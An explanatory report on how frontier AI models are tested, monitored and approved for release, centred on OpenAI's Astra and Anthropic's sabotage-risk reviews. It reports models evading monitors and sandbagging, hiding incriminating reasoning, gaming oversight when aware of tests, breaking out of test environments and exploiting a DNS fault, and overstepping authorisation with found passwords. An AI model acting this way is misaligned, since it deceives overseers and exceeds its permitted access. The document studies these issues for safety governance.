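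OpenAI also tested its monitors by instructing Astra to evade them. The model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes evade the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages in the model's written reasoning. These results show what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring, but not how often it would try to without being told.

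### Early use

Data from real use has an advantage over any set of test prompts, because the requests are the ones people actually make. Before a public release, it comes mainly from the company's own staff. OpenAI first made Astra available internally for a restricted period, then more widely as a coding agent. It also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding tool, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. (A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.)

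Half as many flags means half as much misbehaviour only if the monitoring detects it equally well in both models. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop may be due to concealment. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, but a reviewer would want to see the flags based on actions alone.

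Staff also differ from ordinary users. Engineers who use a model for coding are unlikely to discover how it responds to a lonely teenager. An A/B test reaches ordinary users, but it exposes them to any faults in the model and may end before a slow harm such as emotional dependence becomes visible.

Monitoring can at least shorten exposure to a problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI expanded in August for training, testing and internal use. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and send possible problems to automated investigators. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unlike most early-use data, this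 system can limit the damage from a problem, provided the monitors recognise it.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers run a model through $n$ conversations and find no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is $p$, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5 percent:

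$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

The solution is the 95 percent upper bound. When $p$ is small, it is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

With 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 1 in 1,000. That may sound reassuring until one considers a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in the test is

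$$1 - 0.9999^{3000} \approx 0.26$$

so about three times out of four, the testers would see nothing. If users then had 100 million conversations with the model, the harm would occur about 10,000 times.

| Clean conversations | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that the test would show a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 percent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26 percent |
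| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95 percent |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the grader notices every failure and the conversations are independent. A grader that misses half of the failures doubles the bound. If testers make 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 scenarios, the evidence may be closer to that from 30 conversations, for which the bound is 1 in 10.

The bound applies to real use only if the test conversations are a random sample of real use, which they almost never are. Testers choose prompts because they are difficult, easy to grade or related to a known danger. This can be an advantage, but only if the testers know which topics to check. If a model gives dangerous advice in a tenth of conversations about stopping a medicine, and one conversation in 1,000 is about that, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. A test of 3,000 random conversations would probably miss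 the fault, while 30 conversations about stopping a medicine would reveal it 96 percent of the time.

On 9 September, OpenAI added a statement to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Harms nobody thought to test

More prompts of the same kind won't reveal a fault that such prompts don't test for. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its intended limits when a task is very hard or impossible.

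Adding a test after each failure is sensible, but the new test's result is mainly evidence about that failure, especially if the company has also trained the model to avoid it. For this reason, OpenAI's revision of 9 September specifies which alignment evaluations staff built after training, and how the new one relates to training and to the Hugging Face incident. An evaluation built after training is better evidence that good behaviour extends to unfamiliar situations, because nobody could have tuned the model to it.

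Expert testers who say that a model feels "off" can also alert reviewers to faults outside the planned tests. Their reports are among the little evidence reviewers have that doesn't depend on someone having identified the harm beforehand.

### Testing one version and releasing another

Companies often keep training a model while testers examine an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through training. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Early access gives testers more time, but later training can change the behaviour they measured. Their results apply to the released model only if the company shows that the later changes don't matter, for instance by repeating a good sample of the tests on the final version.

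Pooling transcripts from several versions of a model can make a test of the final version look larger than it is. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts at random from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final model. If a quarter of such a sample came from the final model, and none of those transcripts showed sandbagging, the upper bound on the final model's sandbagging rate would be 3/250, or 1.2 percent. Counting all 1,000 transcripts would make it appear to be 0.3 percent. Testing the snapshots is still worthwhile because it can reveal when a problem began.

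Test settings can also be wrong. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. OpenAI also cautions in Astra's system card that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first launched. A reviewer comparing two models therefore needs the exact version and settings behind each score, including the system prompt, tools and filters.

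### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that, in reply, a company spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, said that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous", and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair".

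A reviewer can learn more about whether testing was adequate from a list of the tests that the schedule left out than from the number of days it lasted. Automated tests can run many thousands of conversations in the time a person needs for a few, so a short programme may now include more trials than a long one once did. Other work is much harder to speed up. Experts need time to learn how to get the best from a new model, biology experiments can go only as fast as the cells grow, and someone has to investigate strange results.

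Later accounts suggest that release dates did affect how the evidence was gathered. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reported that two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of new models during testing, months before the models broke out of their test environments. The employees said the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that the company was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* also includes OpenAI's response that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

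Both sides have evidence. OpenAI paused training in August and abandoned a release in September, but both decisions followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Robinson's view deserves particular weight because he saw the files for a dozen launches, but he was judging the company's whole culture and did not publish a comparison of testing times.

### Models that recognise a test

Calculations based on a clean result also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model with evaluation awareness can tell, or at least guess, that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than usual, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use.

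Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, 3,000 test conversations without misbehaviour provide no evidence about its behaviour in use, nor would 3 million. If it recognises 90 percent of them, only about 300 conversations are informative, and the reviewer doesn't know which. The upper bound on the misbehaviour rate is then 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

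The AI publication Transformer called Astra remarkably aware of being evaluated and raised the concern that it might be pretending to behave well to pass. OpenAI looks for this in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The company counts cases of "metagaming", in which the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. When the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is meant to show, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". After the launch, the company revised this part of the system card to stress that these measurements cover only what the model puts into words. A low count could mean that the model rarely thinks about tests, or that it rarely writes such thoughts down.

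Nobody can yet certify that a capable model has not recognised a test as a test, but two methods partly address the problem. One is to make the tests more like real work, as OpenAI did with its simulation of Codex tasks. The other is to identify internal features associated with awareness of being tested and suppress them during trials, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. If behaviour gets worse with those features suppressed, the original results were probably too favourable. Unchanged behaviour is some reassurance, provided the researchers suppressed the right features.

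### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The writer of a safety case has to make this argument explicitly, whereas a list of test results leaves the reviewer to work out whether the system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

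Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new coding agent. A very short safety case might look like this:

- Claim: for three months, staff can use the agent on the company's code with an acceptably low risk of unnoticed sabotage.
- Argument: the agent rarely attempts sabotage, and a monitor catches most attempts.
- Evidence: the agent made no attempt in 30,000 simulated tasks, and the monitor caught 95 of 100 attempts that staff had planted.
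- Assumptions: the agent behaves in real use as it did in the simulation, real attempts are no harder to spot than planted ones, and nobody changes the agent or gives it more access.

The reviewer can now check the reasoning. By the rule of three, the agent might attempt sabotage in up to 1 task in 10,000. The monitor might miss about 10 percent of attempts rather than 5, because 100 planted attempts are a small sample. If staff set the agent a million tasks, the evidence is compatible with 100 sabotage attempts, of which 10 go unnoticed. People can then debate whether that number of missed attempts is acceptable. They also know what would invalidate the case. If someone gives the agent internet access in the second month, for example, an assumption fails and the company has to review the case again.

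Anthropic sketched possible safety arguments and estimated that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, so it aimed for a clear, checkable argument, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

The parts of an argument can also depend on each other. In November 2026 Apollo Research, an outside group that had already tested earlier OpenAI models, agreed to work inside the company and assess four claims. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim is convincing only if attempts would be detectable, so Astra's ability to keep incriminating information out of its reasoning weakens both the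 third claim and the fourth.

General-purpose models also make it hard to say what a safety case covers. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers draw a boundary around the system and then specify the conditions in which it will operate. They usually argue that the system is safe for its intended use under those conditions, not that it is safe against deliberate attack. An aircraft operates within a range of speeds and altitudes, but people use a chatbot for almost anything, including attacks. Long concludes that it isn't clear how to apply these methods to advanced AI. The difficulty is smaller for a narrow use such as the coding agent above.

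### OpenAI's proposal for training

Most of this evidence concerns whether to release a model. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under test, so a review just before release would have come too late. In October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, noted that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. OpenAI had already reacted in August by keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour and check its safeguards.

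On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

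The documentation would cover alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, staff would repair training tasks that reward cheating and track how often the model recognises a test, with limits that would block progress if exceeded. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, since a model scored on its thoughts may learn to hide them. For containment, staff would use versions of the model in training to attack their own test environments. Monitoring would automatically pause a run if nobody answered a high-priority alert in time. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use by staff or the public. By November, though, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

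The main objection to safety cases is that the author sets out to show that the system is safe. They look for evidence of safety and may not look hard for evidence of danger, especially when a release depends on the outcome. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire in flight in 2006, is a well-known example. The problem is worse in AI because the author can often choose among many tests, each with several possible settings.

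According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI assigns another team member to look for weaknesses in the case and write a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

A dissenter is a good remedy for one-sidedness, but needs access to all the results and enough time to run new tests. A dissenter who sees only the evidence the author selected can find errors in the argument but not a failed test the author left out. The training team could also write a polite response and change nothing, so it would be better to require the team to state, before the results come in, which results would make it abandon the claim.

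In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) raises a deeper objection, which a dissent report can't resolve. He thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under strong pressure to continue, and companies would go on taking the same risks "with a stamp of approval". He would rather have governments restrict AI progress now while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. He also points out that a company can be dangerous even when a deployment is safe, for example because thieves could steal its methods.

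Westover is probably right that nobody can make a convincing case for the most capable models. Such a case would have to assume that the model behaves in use as it does in tests and that monitors would notice if it didn't, and OpenAI's own results for Astra undermine both assumptions. But without a convincing case, the reviewers should refuse the run, and a written case makes the missing step harder to overlook. Westover's real objection is that they will approve it anyway. OpenAI showed that it can refuse a model when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra for doing worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Refusing is harder when the scores are good and the problem is a gap in the argument that they show the model is safe.

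## Who approves a release and on what terms

Very few people can refuse a release. At OpenAI, that power belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer hold it jointly. Other people advise them, a few can overrule them, and some only hear about the decision afterwards. Companies often call all of these roles "oversight", so following one decision from start to finish helps to tell them apart.

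### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

For the severe dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group up to two documents. The group uses the Capabilities Report, which contains the test results, to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists each way the harm could happen with the protection against it and describes how well the protections work.

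The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the protections inadequate and suggest stronger ones or narrower terms. OpenAI wants these requests to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The recommendation then goes to Altman or his delegate, who makes the decision and accepts any risk that remains despite the protections.

OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group, which in the framework's words cannot "filibuster". The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Members who recommend against a release therefore need the people whose plans they opposed to reappoint them, which can put pressure on them even if nobody loses a seat over it.

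The group does have some influence because OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, so a chief executive who overrides the group has to expect staff to find out.

OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a decision by the chief executive, Sam Altman, or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. But a release does not need the board's approval beforehand, and the framework sets no deadline for telling the committee about a disagreement. If the board learns of one after the launch, it can order a rollback, but by then people have already used the model. In the EU, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models there, also oversee the most serious risks. OpenAI does not say whether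 they could stop a release that Altman had approved.

All these people depend on the staff who prepare the evidence. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The dispute matters for every later approval, because an advisory group can't make up for a weak report if nobody has the time or expertise to write a better one.

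### Setting the standard for Astra

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of any model that reaches the Critical level, as GPT-6 Astra did, until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On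 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and required stronger safeguards. It began releasing Astra two days later.

OpenAI handled the uncertainty well. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it, so doubtful evidence leads to more protection. It also set no end date for the pause. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed with the affected work for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

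The weak point is that OpenAI changes its framework the same way it approves a release: the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the leadership decides. OpenAI therefore had to work out what a Critical model required while it had one waiting for release. It may have chosen a good standard, but an approval is more convincing when the people who want the release did not also set the standard. Anthropic separates these roles somewhat better, since its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and its board approves them.

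### A review at every stage

In November 2026, OpenAI said it reviews a model's safety before staff use and before public release to check whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

OpenAI changes its mix of protections as a model moves from research to use by staff. During research, OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the system. Once staff start using a model, it may have access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). OpenAI then depends more on the model's good behaviour, controls built into the surrounding system, and real-time monitoring.

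A stage review approves a model together with its access and protections, and one wrong setting can make that approval invalid. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration fault in DNS, the internet's address lookup system, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home.

It is less clear who carries out the reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The "may" is understandable, because a company with many experimental models can't take every one to a senior group. But if the team that makes a determination also chooses whether to refer it, the group will mostly see cases the team already doubts. It will miss mistakes made with confidence, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A safer rule would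 be to send the group the first public release of every frontier model and a random sample of the other decisions.

### Anthropic's extra approvals

At Anthropic, the main document that needs approval is the periodic Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of the company's policy, internal experts write a draft. Colleagues then criticise it, looking for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with this feedback and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop and deploy models.

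After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose some of its directors. Including the feedback is a good arrangement because directors can read the objections without an employee having to bypass the chief executive.

The board and the Trust are usually only told, but both have to approve the report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 without advanced AI. Competitors' models raise it to 10 in 1,000, and Anthropic's new model would raise it to 11 in 1,000. The total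 is alarming, but Anthropic could truthfully say that its own contribution is small. It is reasonable to require more than two executives to accept this argument, because every competitor could use it too, and then none of them would stop.

This rule, however, gives the executives an incentive to favour the lower risk estimate in borderline cases. They can approve the report themselves if they find the risk low in absolute terms, but they need two more bodies to agree if they find it high yet excusable. Anthropic recognised a similar problem in its old policy, where declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive protections or even a pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, lists this problem among the company's reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

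Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. They think this would cost relatively little and make the company more accountable. It would also be harder for Anthropic to avoid the requirement by judging the risks to be low, although its own staff would still measure the capability. By July, Anthropic had given the Trust regular briefings and the power to request an outside review, but had not adopted this suggestion.

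Between Risk Reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models and settles questions about what the policy means. The officer is a staff member, so the second person to sign a report may work for the first. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a "critical capability level" could go on general release only after an appropriate governance body had found the safety case adequate. This gave the body a stronger role than OpenAI's advisory group, whose recommendation OpenAI's leadership can reject. Google did not commit to one body, but gave several internal councils as examples.

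Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, was closer to OpenAI's arrangement. Specialists assessed the residual risk, and a leadership team could then approve the model, ask for more tests or require more protections. In August 2025, xAI planned to give each major risk an owner responsible for reducing it. This is useful, but being responsible for a risk doesn't necessarily give someone the authority to stop a release.

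### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay within its authorisation reliably enough. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that keeping a model within its scope trades off against avoiding "laziness" when a task runs into difficulty. Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to update a price list, but the agent doesn't have permission to edit the file. A lazy agent gives up at once, even if it could have prepared the new prices and asked for access. An overeager one finds a colleague's saved password and finishes the job. The overeager agent would score higher on a test that counts completed tasks, and a busy customer might also prefer it until something went wrong. OpenAI turned down a model that was better in a way customers would have noticed.

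It had released GPT-6 Astra that same month, even though that model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The two decisions are consistent if approval depends on whether the protections suit the danger. A company can limit who can use a model's hacking abilities and block suspicious requests. These measures are less effective against an agent that oversteps its permissions during an ordinary task, because neither the customer nor the request is suspicious.

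CBS News attributes the decision only to the company. Jain may have made it, advised on it or just explained it. The formal procedure worked if the Safety Advisory Group recommended refusal and Altman agreed. But if Altman stopped the release without asking the group, the cautious result depended on his judgement at the time. An outsider would want to know which happened before relying on the procedure for the next model.

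### Approvals that people had to check

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve any sufficiently powerful model, such as GPT-4, before either company released it. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that in the winter of 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that this board had approved three contentious changes to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that the board had approved only one.

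Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting the joint board's approval. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to the New York Times in 2024, Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. The company later acknowledged that it had used GPT-4 and said the joint board had approved the tests afterwards.

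A third case concerned GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go to the joint board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so.

These accounts come partly from people who had fallen out with Altman. The directors dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within days. A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, had caused the dismissal. The cases therefore don't prove that the unapproved changes were dangerous, or that Altman knew his statements were wrong, since he could have misunderstood what a colleague told him.

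These cases show that a verbal assurance is a poor substitute for a record of approval. Toner could check the chief executive's assurance because she asked for the documents, but a director who relied on it would have voted on false information. In India, the joint board could not prevent a test that nobody had submitted to it. If either company's systems had blocked new models without a valid approval on file, Microsoft would have discovered the missing approval before the test began.

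### Whether someone else should have a veto

There are good reasons to let the chief executive decide whether to approve a release. The chief executive is one of the few people who can see its effects on customers, security, staff and competitors all at once, and can also act quickly and fund fixes. Everyone also knows who made the decision if it turns out badly.

But the same person is responsible for the company's growth. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development before safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the suit, and a court has yet to test its claims.

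A conflict of interest can distort the decision even if the executive judges the risk correctly. Suppose an immediate release is worth $B$ to the company, and with probability $p$ it causes harm $H$, of which the company itself bears a share $s$. If executives consider only the company's money, they release when

$$B > p\,s\,H$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a release would earn the company \$100 million but might cause \$10 billion of harm. If the company would pay for a tenth of the harm, the release is profitable as long as the probability of harm is below 10 percent. If it had to pay for all of it, the limit would be 1 percent. At any probability between the two, the release is good for the company but bad overall. This leaves out the benefit to users of a better model. If the release were worth another \$100 million to them, the overall limit would rise to 2 percent, still far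 below the company's.

Giving a veto to someone without a stake in the sales reduces this problem. European law has a similar rule for medicines, under which a manufacturer can't sell a batch until a "qualified person" certifies that the company made and tested it as its authorisation requires. This person often works for the manufacturer, but has legal duties that a manager can't waive. The rule works well partly because the authorisation specifies what a good batch is. Someone with a veto over a chatbot would have to rely much more on judgement, because they would have no specification as complete.

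Someone with a veto can also use it too often. If people blame them for every harmful release but never for delaying a useful one, their safest choice is always to refuse. Refusals therefore need written reasons too, including what would change the decision.

Delaying a fix can cause harm. In April 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the model's flattery. Waiting for a committee on Tuesday would have left users with the worst of it for two more days. OpenAI lets its Safety Advisory Group use a fast track for urgent risks. It would be simpler to let one person on duty restrict a model or roll it back immediately, and to require full approval before anyone lifts the restriction. An emergency edit to the prompt can introduce a new fault, so its approval should lapse after a few days unless someone reviews the edit.

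The other danger is that two people sign and each relies on the other. A safety officer may assume the chief executive has considered the wider consequences, while the chief executive assumes the officer would have refused to sign if there were anything to worry about. They can avoid this by answering different questions. The officer certifies that the risk is below a stated limit, and the chief executive certifies that the release is worth the remaining risk.

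A separate veto is probably justified for decisions that are both dangerous and hard to reverse, such as the first public release of a model above a severe capability threshold, or any release of such a model's weights. Management can still approve routine changes, provided that staff record the decision. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines let any one of several senior leaders stop a training run. But these leaders are part of the same management, so this protects better against one person's mistake than against commercial pressure on all of them.

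### What the signature should state

A signature is only useful if people can tell exactly what it approved. Take the safety case for a coding agent that a company's engineers would use for three months. A short approval based on it might contain the following:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Checkpoint 41, system prompt 7, terminal and code search, monitor 3 |
| Permitted use | The company's engineers, on internal code, without internet access |
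| Evidence seen | Safety case of 2 March, results of the simulated tasks and the planted sabotage, one written dissent |
| Conditions | The monitor covers every task, and staff answer serious alerts within 30 minutes |
| Expiry | 2 June, or any earlier change to the agent, its access or the monitor |
| Decision | Names of the adviser and the approver, what each recommended or decided, and why |

The approved version has to include the model's settings as well as its weights, or nobody can use the approval to detect a mistake like OpenAI's cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time.

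The permitted use should be narrow enough that an engineer can tell when a plan goes beyond it. "Internal use" could cover both a researcher asking questions and an agent with access to all of the company's code, which carry very different risks.

Approvers should list the evidence they read. The list shows when a bad result arrived only after the signature, and if a result was available earlier but isn't listed, somebody has to explain why the approver didn't see it. The list should also include important tests that staff did not finish, because knowingly accepting a gap is a different decision from approving a release without having heard about it.

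Conditions work best when someone can measure whether they are met and knows what to do if they aren't. OpenAI's "Control Room" can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT Home. A company can test a limit like that every week and suspend the approval if the system misses it. A condition such as "robust monitoring" is too vague to test, so people are left to argue about whether it has been met while the model is still running.

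OpenAI records when its reasons for accepting a risk may lapse, which prepares it for expected changes. A fixed expiry date also helps with unexpected ones. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower limit on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use models. A model can therefore become more dangerous after its approval, even if the company changes nothing, because attackers have learned more about it.

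The company also has to decide in advance what happens on the expiry date. Engineers can stop using a coding agent until someone renews its approval. Suddenly shutting down a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use could itself do harm, so it would be better to freeze any expansion of access and send the decision to the board. The signed approval should specify this default, because by the expiry date the people who would have to restrict a popular model will have a strong reason to extend its approval instead.

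## Review by people outside the company

Nearly everyone who tests, defends and approves a model change works for the company that wants to make it. External reviewers do not. They may test the model, check the company's reasoning about it, inspect the company's systems from inside, or audit whether staff followed the company's procedure. A favourable result means something different for each kind of review, though companies tend to call them all independent assessment.

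### What each kind of review can establish

Outside reviewers could check different things about the coding agent discussed earlier, whose safety case relied on a monitor to catch sabotage. A tester could give the agent new tasks and see how it behaves. Someone checking the reasoning would ask whether 100 planted attempts are enough to judge the monitor, and whether real attempts would be harder to spot. An outside assessor working inside the company could search the logs to see whether the monitor ran on every task. An auditor of the procedure would check that the right person signed the approval before engineers got the agent, and that the engineers stopped using it when the approval expired.

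If an engineer had switched the monitor off for a week, the tester and the reader of the argument would probably never know. The auditor might rate a careful procedure highly even if it reached the wrong answer. The inside assessor is most likely to find the gap in monitoring, but only in systems the company opens to inspection.

Testing by outsiders is well established. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long unsupervised tasks, deception, the planning of laboratory work and cyberattacks, among other things, and let the outside teams use their own methods. But testers also need facts that testing can't reveal, such as whether anything in the model's training makes the results misleading. METR, one of the outside testers, therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of points to confirm. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers increased its confidence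 in its results. Because OpenAI supplied those answers, the outside test still depended partly on the company's word.

### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer can be independent in some ways and not in others. Independence depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer, what they may see, whom they may question, what they may publish, and whether their findings can stop a release.

A company that chooses its own reviewer can look for a lenient one. Say that each of three honest reviewers has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw in a safety argument. If the company sounds out all three and hires one who missed it, its chance of getting a favourable report rises to

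$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$$

provided the three make their mistakes independently. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping. They also want reviewers to disclose their financial ties, and to wait for a period before moving between the industry and the groups that audit it.

Reviewers may be lenient towards companies that pay them, a problem familiar from accounting. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from other services to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, than from auditing it. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one motive for leniency, but a group that studies unreleased models has another, because it can't do that work if companies stop inviting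 it.

An outside assessor's access to staff probably matters more than it seems to. Suppose three of a company's 200 researchers know that a safety test went wrong. An assessor who interviews ten of the 200 at random has only about a 14 percent chance of meeting one of the three. If anyone can approach the assessor in private, and each of the three has a 30 percent chance of doing so, the assessor has about a 66 percent chance of hearing of the problem. If a rule that the assessor must tell management before such a conversation cuts each person's chance of coming forward to 5 percent, the assessor's chance drops back to about 14 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even a long list of approved interviews is a poor replacement for letting any employee approach the assessor in private.

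The most important question about publication is whether a reviewer may disclose that the company removed something, because readers who know about a gap can take it into account.

None of the reviews below gave outsiders the power to delay a model. OpenAI acted on some of METR's recommendations about the open-weight gpt-oss models, but it was free to ignore them. Outsiders have to rely on publicity and on people inside the company who read their findings and can act on them.

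### METR checks Anthropic's argument

The best documented check of a company's reasoning dates from October 2025, when Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk together with an internal review by two of its staff and an outside review by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

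Anthropic made the general claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic also examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code, corrupting the training data of later models, and escaping the company's control.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the unpublished material METR received. This included the full report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also interviewed key employees.

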